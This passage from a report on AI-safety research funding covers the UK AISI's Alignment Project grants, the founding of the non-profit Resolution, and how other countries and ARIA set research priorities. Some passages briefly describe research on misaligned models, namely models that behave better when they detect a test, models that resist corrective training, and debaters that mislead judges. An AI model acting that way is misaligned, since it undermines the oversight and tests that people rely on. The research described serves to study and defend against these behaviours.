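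There is still a good case for a short first stage. If a full proposal takes even one week of work, the short first stage saved the 700 teams rejected at that point about 15 years of researcher time in total. The second stage was also selective. The panel and board rejected 41 proposals that AISI's staff had picked and helped to improve, although a limited budget may explain some of those decisions.

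AISI gave rejected applicants individual feedback only if they had reached the shortlist. About 700 teams did not learn whether AISI found their problem unimportant, their plan unrealistic or their team too inexperienced. Writing to each team would have taken weeks, but AISI could publish totals with little work, such as how many applications each research area attracted and how many failed on relevance. Those figures would help show whether people who disagreed with AISI's priorities had applied and been rejected, or had never applied. AISI does not appear to have published them.

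### What the winners study

AISI described three of the projects to illustrate the range.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. A model trained this way might learn that a forum user called a vaccine dangerous, rather than that the vaccine is dangerous. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden agenda.

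The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. In part of their project, they model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also want to know what people should let AI systems remember. A company can make an AI system forget a conversation, which an employer can't do with an employee. The rewinding protocol by Guan and colleagues relies on the same kind of forgetting.

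Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball that rolls downhill and stops in whichever valley it reaches, so it is hard to predict which solution training will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which behaves more like a ball rolling without friction. It keeps moving, but its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can work out where it is likely to end up. The team will test the method on larger models and study whether developers could use it to steer training towards a complicated, aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is available.

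Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two further grants at Stanford, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports one to economists at the Toulouse School of Economics and Northwestern University. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada. With the ELLIS grant and AISI's three examples, that makes eleven grants.

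| Project | Leading institutions | Closest area in AISI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, Canada | Probabilistic methods |
| Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Yale and MIT, US | Economic theory and game theory |
| Predictable optimisers | Stanford, US | Learning theory |
| A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned AI | Stanford, US | Learning theory |
| The data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Stanford, US | Learning theory |
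| Misalignment, robustness and trust between people and AI | Toulouse, France, and Northwestern, US | Economic theory and game theory |
| Models that can tell when someone is testing them | ELLIS Institute, Germany | Benchmark design and evaluation |
| Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto, Canada | Economic theory and game theory |
| Corrective training for models that resist it | Alberta, Canada | Post-training and elicitation |
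| Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Toronto, Canada | Learning theory |
| Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Alberta, Canada | Probabilistic methods |

Nine of the eleven projects fit best in the five areas that AISI placed at the theoretical end of its list, as one would expect from a team that wanted more theorists in the field. But the eleven are less than a fifth of the total, and the matches are approximate. LawZero, for example, is building a system as well as studying probability. AISI also mentioned cognitive science among the winners' fields, and none of the eleven clearly belongs there.

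The awards do suggest that AISI reached people outside the usual circle of safety researchers. Yonatan Kahn's project at Toronto uses high-energy physics to study whether a model has learned the true pattern in its data or only something that resembles it. This is hard to tell with text from the web, because nobody knows the true pattern. Kahn plans to generate data from physics, where researchers know the pattern and can compare it with what the model learned. Bei Jiang's project at Alberta is close to the imaginary one from Lisbon. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where Jiang is a fellow, she will use statistical tools that other fields already apply to rare events but AI researchers seldom use.

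None of the announcements of these eleven projects mentions debate, the oversight method AISI's alignment team began with. LawZero's pair of components, one proposing and one checking, comes closest. Together with the grant to Guan and colleagues, who rejected debate, this is fairly good evidence that applicants did not have to share the team's favourite approach. It is weaker evidence about whether they had to share the team's view of the problem.

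The eleven grants overstate Canada's share, because CIFAR announced all its grants together, and none of them has a British lead. The UK government reported that the applications came from 42 countries and the 60 funded projects from eight. This is not strong evidence of bias against the other 34, because at a success rate of 7.5%, a country with ten applications of average quality would win nothing almost half the time, and many of the 42 probably sent fewer than ten.

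The ELLIS grant also shows that AISI's recommended project lengths were flexible. In July, AISI had suggested four to six months for projects it paid for directly. ELLIS named DSIT as its funder and said the grant would pay for five full-time researchers for two years. Their subject, test awareness, is close to the sandbagging research in AISI's agenda.

### From £15 million to £27 million

When AISI announced the awards, it also named six new backers: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The new money, £12 million, brought the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the fund.

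This meant that a company whose systems AISI tests was paying for a large share of AISI's grants. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and would only increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support in that round. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

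The dates support OpenAI's account, because shortlisted applicants had to submit full proposals in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. If AISI had ranked the proposals by then, the extra money would have funded more of them further down the ranking without changing the order. At an average of £450,000 per project, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 more.

However, AISI had given every funder the right to score applications by its own criteria, and AISI has not published a ranking or said which projects OpenAI's money supports. OpenAI may have declined to use that right, or joined too late. It could also have influence without scoring applications, because AISI has a reason to avoid offending a company that gave it £5.6 million if it hopes for more. Nothing suggests that this affected the first 60 awards, and at least one of them could be uncomfortable for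 AI companies. If the ELLIS team finds that leading models behave better when they detect a test, some of the companies' own safety results will look less convincing.

OpenAI also argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. That division of labour suits AISI's theoretical list. It would be worse if only companies studied their own best models, but AISI also tests them.

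A partner in the fund could direct its own money, as CIFAR did. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute $1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR. All four projects that CIFAR then funded are at Canadian universities. Each receives 165,000 Canadian dollars, about £90,000, for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs $660,000 in total, which leaves enough of the $1 million to extend only two of them.

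Canada's money therefore supported Canadian researchers through CIFAR's own programme, which means the "fund" was partly separate budgets that shared a call and a list of applicants. Brooks did not say whether CIFAR chose the four from proposals that AISI's panel had recommended, and it is unclear whether AISI counted them among its 60.

UK AISI has described the £27 million in two ways. In February 2026 it called the sum the total funding "available for alignment research", and the government used similar words. By August, AISI had written on the fund's website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

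The February announcements, which described £27 million as available, are a safer guide to the first 60 grants than AISI's later statement that it had awarded the full sum. The government was then planning a second round for the summer, which would be odd if the first had used all the money and no more was coming. None of the February announcements from AISI, the government or OpenAI gives a total for the grants themselves, so AISI's later statement is the only evidence that it awarded all £27 million. That is possible, since it would average £450,000 for each of 60 projects, well within the range AISI had offered. AISI may also have funded more first-round proposals between February and August, as OpenAI expected, which would explain the later figure of "over 60". The £27 million may include computing credits as well as cash.

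### Who can use and publish the results

Grantees own the intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. UK AISI did not say whether AISI alone or all the partners hold this licence. If all the partners do, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft could use the research without paying for it again.

For most alignment research that would be a good result, because a safety technique does more good if every company can adopt it. But it could be a serious problem for a start-up whose main asset is the technique, especially as AISI had offered companies venture capital. Investors might hesitate to buy a stake in something that the start-up's largest potential customers can get for free. No company leads any of the eleven projects, and the February announcements do not mention any investments.

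The rules on publication are vaguer. Staff told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money, and that researchers should clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Some checks are reasonable, because a paper on how models evade monitoring might also help people build models that do so. But AISI published no time limit for objections and no list of acceptable reasons for them. A researcher who found problems with a partner company's model would have to hope that the funding agreement was clearer, and AISI described that agreement as typically not negotiable.

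AISI and its partners do not seem to have blocked any publication. The ELLIS Institute promised to open-source its results, including its benchmarks and the code for changing how models behave, and Guan and colleagues published their protocol.

### Links between advisers, funders and grantees

The clearest link is the award to LawZero, which Bengio founded. He is one of the seven expert advisers UK AISI named for the Alignment Project, and he also sits on AISI's own advisory board. AISI had included his idea for Scientist AI in the list of research areas where it invited work, and it then funded LawZero to do that work.

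When AISI announced the grant, it named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he was an adviser. The government listed him as an adviser in its press release about the awards. Neither AISI nor the government appears to have published a record of anyone stepping aside from the decision.

That silence is not evidence of misconduct. Bengio may have stepped aside without AISI announcing it. Or he may have had no part in judging applications, since AISI's published account of that process includes no role for the advisers. Scientist AI is also a prominent idea from one of the best-known researchers in the field, so a panel with no connection to him could easily have chosen it.

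The UK government's descriptions leave the advisers' role unclear. In July 2025 it said the project was "guided by" its advisory board, but in February 2026 it said the board led the project. The conflict of interest is small if this was only a difference in wording, but if the advisers did lead the project, it matters a great deal whether Bengio took part in discussions about which topics or applicants to support.

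AISI's public rule on conflicts of interest is too short to settle this. Staff told applicants that they would consider conflicts from the review of expressions of interest onwards, "to ensure fair assessment". They did not define a conflict, say who would have to withdraw, or say whether the rule covered advisers and partners as well as reviewers. A short list of who withdrew from which decisions would answer most questions about LawZero without revealing anything about rejected applicants.

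Other connections are weaker. Zico Kolter, another adviser, sat on OpenAI's board, but there is no sign that he was involved in OpenAI's contribution. Three of the four Canadian grantees, Zhijing Jin, Linglong Kong and Jiang, already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs when CIFAR funded them. Apart from LawZero, none of the eleven projects has a lead at an organisation that AISI lists as an adviser's workplace.

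## February to December 2026: what became of the second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its first 60 alignment grants and promised to open applications for the next round that summer. By 13 August, it had posted a notice on the Alignment Project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". In the meantime, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team had started a non-profit, which within weeks had raised several times as much as the Alignment Project.

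### No call and no stated reason

AISI did not explain the change. It still expected to run "further academic grant programs" and told researchers to check its main grants page. The word "academic" may mean that these programs would exclude companies, which could apply to the Alignment Project.

At the end of May, AISI's *Grants* page listed only the systemic safety grants, which had closed, and the Challenge Fund, which AISI still described as if it were open, ten months after the closing date on Contracts Finder. AISI does not appear to have opened a new call by early December.

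A shortage of staff is the most likely explanation. AISI's staff had screened the first-round proposals and helped improve the shortlisted ones, and some of those staff had probably since left. Money may also have run short, since AISI put the first-round awards at over £27 million, which was all the partners had announced. But AISI expected to run other grant programmes, so it probably had some money left. The timing was also awkward, because the government announced in July that it would move AISI to the Cabinet Office.

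AISI still considered the problem unsolved. In November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The Alignment Project was set up partly to look for such proof. The directors also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). If they are right, a lost year of research matters more now than it would have in 2025.

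### Who left, and when

Irving took a job as a research director at AISI in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favourite job to date and said he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He gave no sign of a quarrel over the agenda or the fund. He planned to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". AISI may struggle to find one, as Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it finds talented junior people much easier to hire than senior researchers.

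The new organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) covered the launch on 15 June and quoted the founders' claim that "alignment is not on track". Two weeks after the launch, Irving renamed it Resolution because a friend had just started a software verification company also called Sequent.

Resolution named two other founders from AISI's alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. Pfau had co-written the debate safety case sketch. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The fund therefore lost one of the people who ran it and one of the people who had worked out its research questions. David Africa is now at Resolution too, according to MATS's *David Demitri Africa*. In the interview, Irving cited a paper Africa wrote at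 AISI, which found that training a model to be consistent can make its written reasoning harder to follow.

The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI. The theory is a branch of mathematics that helps explain which of many possible solutions a learning system settles on. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post to work on it.

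Resolution mentioned "more researchers" from AISI's alignment team but did not say how many. Its list of founders did not include Benjamin Hilton, AISI's head of alignment, so part of the team may well have stayed. In October, AISI still listed alignment on its home page as one of the solutions it was working on.

### A grant several times the size of the fund

In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced $160 million (about £120 million) for Resolution. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. The base grant alone is about three times the £27 million that AISI had gathered from a coalition of 16 funders, including AISI itself. Pirate Wires (2026) quoted Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling the Resolution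 grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

Resolution had its money confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, whereas AISI took almost seven months from opening its call to announcing awards. The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, which had to choose among 800 applications while Coefficient Giving was considering a single proposal from a well-known researcher. But Coefficient Giving has also removed steps from its process. It explained in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A $160 million grant is not typical and may have needed more, but Coefficient Giving described no open call or outside panel for it.

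Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025. The Alignment Project was one of the largest sources of grants for technical alignment when AISI opened it, but a minor one a year later. AISI has not argued that alignment no longer needs as much public money, though it reasonably could have, since it had wanted to fund areas that others neglected. Depending on one philanthropist also creates problems for a field. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and recently agreed to give more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief executive advised the Alignment Project.

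Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for tools the field shares. Like AISI, Resolution will choose its own research priorities and decide which outsiders to pay.

### How Resolution's agenda compares with AISI's

| Subject | AISI's list for applicants, July 2025 | Resolution's plans, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and other methods for supervising AI | Ten problems under complexity theory, and more in other sections | One of the first research areas |
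| How models learn | A section of its own | One of the first research areas |
| Estimating very rare failures | Part of probabilistic methods | Part of "heuristic arguments", which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof |
| Game theory | A section shared with economics | An area that also covers agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason about themselves and others |
| Personas, or the character traits a model acquires | No section | One of the first research areas |
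| Philosophy | No section | One of the first research areas |
| AI control, cognitive science, cryptography, benchmarks | Sections of their own or shared | Not among the first areas |

Most of the theoretical half of AISI's list survived the move. UK AISI had told learning theorists that a model might do well in training and still act unsafely in a different setting. Resolution starts from the same worry and still wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes safe given enough time and data. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then move actual training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove them for real neural networks.

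Irving's distrust of purely experimental work comes partly from experience. He told 80,000 Hours about a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He expects a similar jump when AI systems become more capable than people, and thinks AI companies' experiments can't show how their systems will behave after it, because none of the data comes from systems that capable.

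Personas are the main addition. People's traits tend to go together, and models seem to learn these connections from human writing. Irving described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without admitting it, and the model also began to praise dictators. If theorists understood such links, developers might be able to preserve a system's good traits as it becomes more capable. AISI had already begun some of this work, including Africa's research, before Resolution took up the topic.

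Resolution later added a team for agent foundations. Its members, who include Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, are studying what concepts are, when agents can trust each other, and whether game theory has the right foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen expressed doubts that a civil servant at AISI would have found harder to publish. He thinks this research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to slowing the race towards it. He also said that joining Resolution was not an endorsement of its other work.

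The biggest change is in method. Irving described the AISI team's approach as a bet on "field building", which meant drawing more experts into alignment. Resolution is betting more heavily on AI systems that do part of the research. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but also to spend heavily on these systems. It does not currently intend to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may reduce their opportunities elsewhere by recruiting experienced researchers who could have led other groups. The Alignment Project was more open to newcomers, provided they had a strong record in another field.

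### One team behind every decision

AISI's alignment team wrote much of the list of topics and probably did most of the screening and follow-up too, so when members left, AISI lost expertise in nearly every part of the process at once. A research council that lost three programme officers could still send the next applications to the same outside reviewers. AISI could hire replacements, but they would have to learn why their predecessors had thought one gap in the debate argument mattered more than another, and they could learn only some of that from the published questions.

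Several of the people involved left AISI for Resolution. The list of questions is still on a public website for anyone to use, while some of its authors built a revised version elsewhere. The grants already awarded stayed with AISI and its partners, but the largest new sum went to the people who had left. Resolution expects its own agenda to change with its staff too, writing that its final set of research areas "will depend on the research directors that join us".

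The departures need not be bad for AISI. A new chief scientist who has not worked on debate could reconsider whether it deserves so much space on the list. The departures also created a second organisation with similar aims and more money, so the research can continue if AISI later changes its priorities or a minister cuts its remit.

But a charity can't replace everything AISI does. Irving pointed out that some of AISI's work is good because it comes from a government and some because AISI employs talented, independent researchers. Only the second advantage can move to Berkeley. He recalled that other governments were much more willing to listen to research by independent groups when AISI presented it alongside its own.

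Irving's continuing role is a possible conflict of interest. He did not say whether his advice to AISI would cover grants. If it does, he would be advising AISI on grants that Resolution, its partners or people it hopes to hire could apply for. AISI could avoid most of the problem by publishing what the role includes and keeping him out of funding decisions.

### What the 60 grantees still have

AISI made its grants as an institution, so a sponsor's departure does not end a project. Someone at AISI must still check grantees' milestones before each monthly payment. In August, AISI still promised on the fund's website that the alignment team could provide an expert to discuss ideas with throughout a project. AISI hasn't said how many grantees have had to change sponsors. A new sponsor can easily read a milestone report, but may be less able to help a theorist with a failed proof.

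Some projects will need this support for a long time. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant, announced in February 2026, will probably run until at least early 2028. CIFAR's four Canadian projects depend less on AISI because CIFAR funds them through its own programme.

The lack of a second round matters more to researchers whose grants are about to end. Someone who left cryptography to spend a year on alignment might have hoped to apply again in 2026. They could now try Coefficient Giving or Resolution's small grants budget, but neither organisation has promised to continue AISI's projects. Resolution might also hire some of the grantees, since it wants experienced theorists and pays well above university salaries. That would keep them in the field but could leave their universities with unfinished projects.

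The rewinding protocol by Guan and colleagues is an early result from work that the fund partly paid for. It is a theoretical advance, but its experiments are far from the research tasks that AISI wants people to be able to supervise. Most of the projects had been running for less than a year by December, too short a time to judge such a theoretical programme.

### When proofs become cheap

AISI closed its call in September 2025, shortly before AI systems became much better at the kind of work it was paying for. Resolution wrote in its launch post that coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so AI could now run experiments automatically. It also cited progress in mathematics, where AI had recently disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

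Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because proofs can be checked. A model can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an experiment on today's models reveals anything about much more capable ones.

Some of AISI's questions suit this approach well. It asked theorists to remove a very large factor from the computation that prover-estimator debate requires, which is a precise mathematical task. A grant that pays a theorist to attempt it for a year is worth less if an AI system can find the proof in a week. The same is true of proving an upper limit on how quickly models forget their safety training, once someone has defined forgetting mathematically. But AISI also asked psychologists to test debate on people, and better theorem-proving won't replace those experiments.

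Choosing the right definition is harder to automate. Resolution suggested that this may be the hardest part of mathematics, and thinks the best human researchers are still better than AI at judging which theorems are worth proving. An AI system might prove that a judge will catch a dishonest debater 99% of the time, as long as the judge's mistakes are random. The proof could be correct and the method still unsafe, because a clever debater would steer the argument towards subjects that the judge reliably gets wrong.

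Chen, Li and Xun found an error in AISI's definition of stability. An AI system might have found it sooner, since Irving considers models very good at looking for counterexamples, but people first had to see that stability was the property that mattered. AISI's related question, about turning unstable arguments into stable ones, is still open.

There is also a reason to be more careful about automating alignment research than other research. Irving asks people to imagine that one new model in five is less capable than its developers hoped, and that one in five has dangerous aims. A company can see that a model is weak, fix the training and try again, but it might not get a second chance with a dangerous one. Researchers therefore tend to notice mistakes in capabilities research, but mistakes in alignment research can stay hidden until they do serious harm. Resolution accepts that its automated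 research may not work in time, and Gillen is unsure how much AI will speed up his team's work.

If AI makes theorems easy to prove, a second call should probably spend less on proofs and more on people who can pose good questions and spot bad assumptions. It could also pay for more AI use. The Alignment Project already offers credits for using companies' models, but AISI designed it before those models could do much original mathematics.

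Recruiting mathematicians, one of AISI's original aims, still looks worthwhile on this view. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, recently approved an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after their first conversation.

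## 2024 to 2026: how institutes in other countries, and one other UK body, set priorities and give grants

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a year after the UK's, and leaves most grant-making to an outside organisation. Its initial budget was C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the AI minister. An office in the minister's department handles policy and international work, and two other bodies run the research.

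CIFAR, the research organisation that also took part in the Alignment Project, runs one stream, which gives grants to researchers who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal body, runs the other, which carries out projects for the government. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives cybersecurity as an example of what the government wanted from this stream. The stream has started 13 projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

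### Who sets the topics in Canada

CIFAR's agreement with the government is worth C$27 million (about £15 million) and runs until March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The Alignment Project started with about the same amount.

CIFAR's first guide to priorities was an outside document, the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A Research Council advises CIFAR on running the programme. The council includes people from CIFAR and the National Research Council, and draws on experts at Canada's three national AI institutes. CIFAR advertised three of the council's places openly, asked applicants for a CV and a statement of up to 250 words, and offered a small honorarium for monthly meetings. Much less is public about what the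 Alignment Project's seven advisers do.

The programme's co-directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, chose a different emphasis from AISI's. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that they would begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility of AI one day threatening humanity's survival. Davidson (2026) wrote in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme covers problems including algorithmic bias and discrimination. By contrast, UK ministers had removed bias from AISI's remit. One of CIFAR's two largest grants supports work on dialect bias, which could make AI models less safe and fair for linguistic minorities.

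CIFAR's calls still reflect the Canadian institute's priorities. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a CIFAR call for researchers in the social sciences and humanities, required applicants to explain how their project addressed those priorities. They include alignment, risk governance and synthetic content (text, images or sound made by AI). Applicants could propose topics outside CIFAR's list of questions. CIFAR also invited criticism of the field, and saw a role for scholars in "critically engaging the concepts, histories, and practices of safety".

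### How CIFAR judges proposals

The Research Council and outside experts judged the proposals in the October 2025 call. Potential impact on society counted for 35% of the assessment, and originality and significance for 25%. The applicants' research record and the project's feasibility counted for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%.

Suppose one proposal scores nine out of ten for impact and originality, seven for the applicants' record, six for the mix of disciplines, and three for feasibility. Its weighted average is 7.5. A proposal that scores seven on everything averages 7.0 and ranks below it. The Alignment Project required proposals to pass every criterion, so it would probably have rejected the first one as unfeasible.

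CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but announced eight in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). The maximum grant was C$70,000 a year for two years, or C$1.12 million across eight projects. Since the awards total over $1M, the winners must on average have received close to the full amount.

A team led from the University of British Columbia is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI themselves. Researchers in Toronto will test whether people become easier to persuade about politics when they talk to the same chatbot repeatedly. A group at Waterloo and Cornell wants to let communities steer a model's behaviour through methods such as quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four, so the result reflects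 how strongly people care as well as what they prefer.

Zhijing Jin, who had won one of CIFAR's alignment grants a month earlier, is on another of the eight teams. Canada has few specialists, and the Research Council draws on the same three AI institutes whose researchers apply for money. The call does not explain how CIFAR handles the conflicts of interest this creates. Grantees must report after the first year and again at the end, and present their findings to the Research Council, which helped choose the projects.

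### What Canada has funded

Brooks (2025) reported ten one-year grants of C$100,000 each in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. In November 2025 CIFAR added two larger teams, which it calls Solution Networks. Each received C$700,000, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One studies dialect bias and the other how to protect courts from AI-generated evidence.

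By March 2026, CIFAR had funded 24 projects for slightly over C$4 million, including the four alignment grants that Brooks announced in February and the eight in March. That was about 15% of its C$27 million, and the agreement was almost a third over. Some of the remaining money has to cover running the programme, but CIFAR would still have to give grants much faster to spend most of it on research by 2029.

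The four alignment grants, about a sixth of the awards, came through AISI's call, so the UK institute helped shape part of Canada's programme too. Davidson (2025) explained in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that Canada had set the money aside for Canadian research from the start.

In June 2026 the Canadian government pledged a much larger sum, another C$50 million, for its institute (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). According to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, the money will support technical research, tests of AI models and monitoring of new risks.

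In September, Canada committed C$150 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) described the joint commitment as up to C$300 million. Canada's share is more than 30 times what CIFAR had awarded to all 24 projects by March.

LawZero is building one kind of AI system, so the Canadian government has put a large amount of money into a single approach. That may be reasonable, because building an advanced model costs far more than a university grant could cover. But CIFAR's process for outside advice and review now applies to only a small part of Canada's spending on AI safety research.

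### Singapore's list of priorities

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should study. They published their list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), on 8 May, two days after AISI's own agenda appeared.

A committee of eight researchers prepared the draft. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They sent the draft to everyone at the conference, then revised it several times after written and in-person comments. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the EU AI Office, and from the institutes of the UK, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Song and colleagues describe how they handled the comments, but not how the organisers chose whom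 to invite.

The list covers only technical research, in three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Song and colleagues also looked for results that rivals would want to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. One example is an agreed threshold beyond which an AI system is too dangerous to release without further protections.

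This process was a stronger check on the choice of topics than anything AISI has documented for its own agenda. Outsiders saw a draft, could object to it, and put their names to the result. But seeking consensus can also remove good ideas. If ten people think a problem is decisive and ninety think it is confused, it will probably be dropped from the list or worded so generally that nobody objects.

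The Consensus set up no fund and assigned no agency to pay for the research, so its effect on public grants is very hard to trace. If Singapore, or anyone else, later funded work on better audits of AI systems, the idea could have come from the Consensus or from one of the lists it summarises.

Song and colleagues drew on the international scientific report and 13 other sources, including AISI's list of priority areas for its Challenge Fund. The contributors also included Bengio, Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris, whom the UK government named as advisers to the Alignment Project three months later.

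Bengio contributed to nearly all of these efforts. He led the international report that guided Canada's first priorities, helped draft Singapore's, and advised AISI. ARIA also named him scientific director of Safeguarded AI, its main AI safety programme. Thirty-three governments backed the international report, so it reflects more than his own views. Still, the agreement between these bodies' priorities would be stronger evidence that the priorities are right if each body had consulted different people.

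### Pledges, and money for someone else's fund

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects institutes or similar offices in ten jurisdictions, announced funding before it wrote its research agenda. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, members and several foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years. The US promised $3.8 million, partly for such research, through its aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following year. It is unclear how much of the total reached researchers.

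Canada and Australia lead the Network's work on synthetic content, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dates its research agenda to July 2025, eight months after the pledges. That agenda influenced some grants. CIFAR made synthetic content a priority in its October call, and the next month it launched the C$700,000 project on AI-made evidence in courts. But Canada paid for that project from its own programme. Institutes seem to have used the Network mainly to agree on topics and test models together, while each country kept control of its own money.

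The Australian AI Safety Institute also put money into another institute's grants. It joined AISI's Alignment Project after applications had closed, so it could not influence the first round's topics as a partner. It contributed at most £6.4 million, the new backers' total minus OpenAI's share. Supporting research this way takes a new institute little work, because AISI had already written the call and found the applicants, but Australia depends on AISI to hold another round.

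The US institute appears to set technical priorities without giving grants. When the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, the department listed its tasks as testing AI models, helping to develop voluntary standards and making agreements with companies. The institute can still influence researchers through the tests and guidelines it publishes. For example, the Singapore Consensus drew on guidelines about misuse from the US standards agency that houses the institute.

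### ARIA lets one director choose

In Britain, ARIA openly leaves most of the decisions about each programme to one person, the programme director. ARIA is a public body with a high degree of independence from government, and it received at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review. Each director picks a field, asks researchers for comments and writes a thesis, a document that explains what the programme should achieve and how. ARIA's leadership must approve the programme, with advice from outside reviewers. The director then recommends which teams to fund and follows their progress in one-to-one meetings.

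ARIA's rules for judging proposals are much more detailed than AISI's. For the largest planned grant in Safeguarded AI, ARIA set out these steps:

1. Staff check each applicant's identity and look for security risks and conflicts of interest.
2. The director and a technical member of staff read the proposal separately, and can reject it for poor quality only if both agree.
3. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, assess the proposals that remain.
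4. The director recommends a set of projects and defends the choice at an internal meeting.
5. ARIA's chief executive approves the final selection.

The outside experts score proposals but cannot approve or reject them. ARIA tells them to expect proposals with uneven strengths, and it does not add up their scores. An unusual idea with one serious weakness therefore has a better chance of funding than under AISI's rules, provided the director likes it.

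Unlike AISI, ARIA also specifies who must withdraw over a conflict of interest. A programme director with a conflict can't see the proposal, and another takes over its evaluation.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, was the first director of Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in dangerous settings if a "gatekeeper" checked everything the AI proposed.

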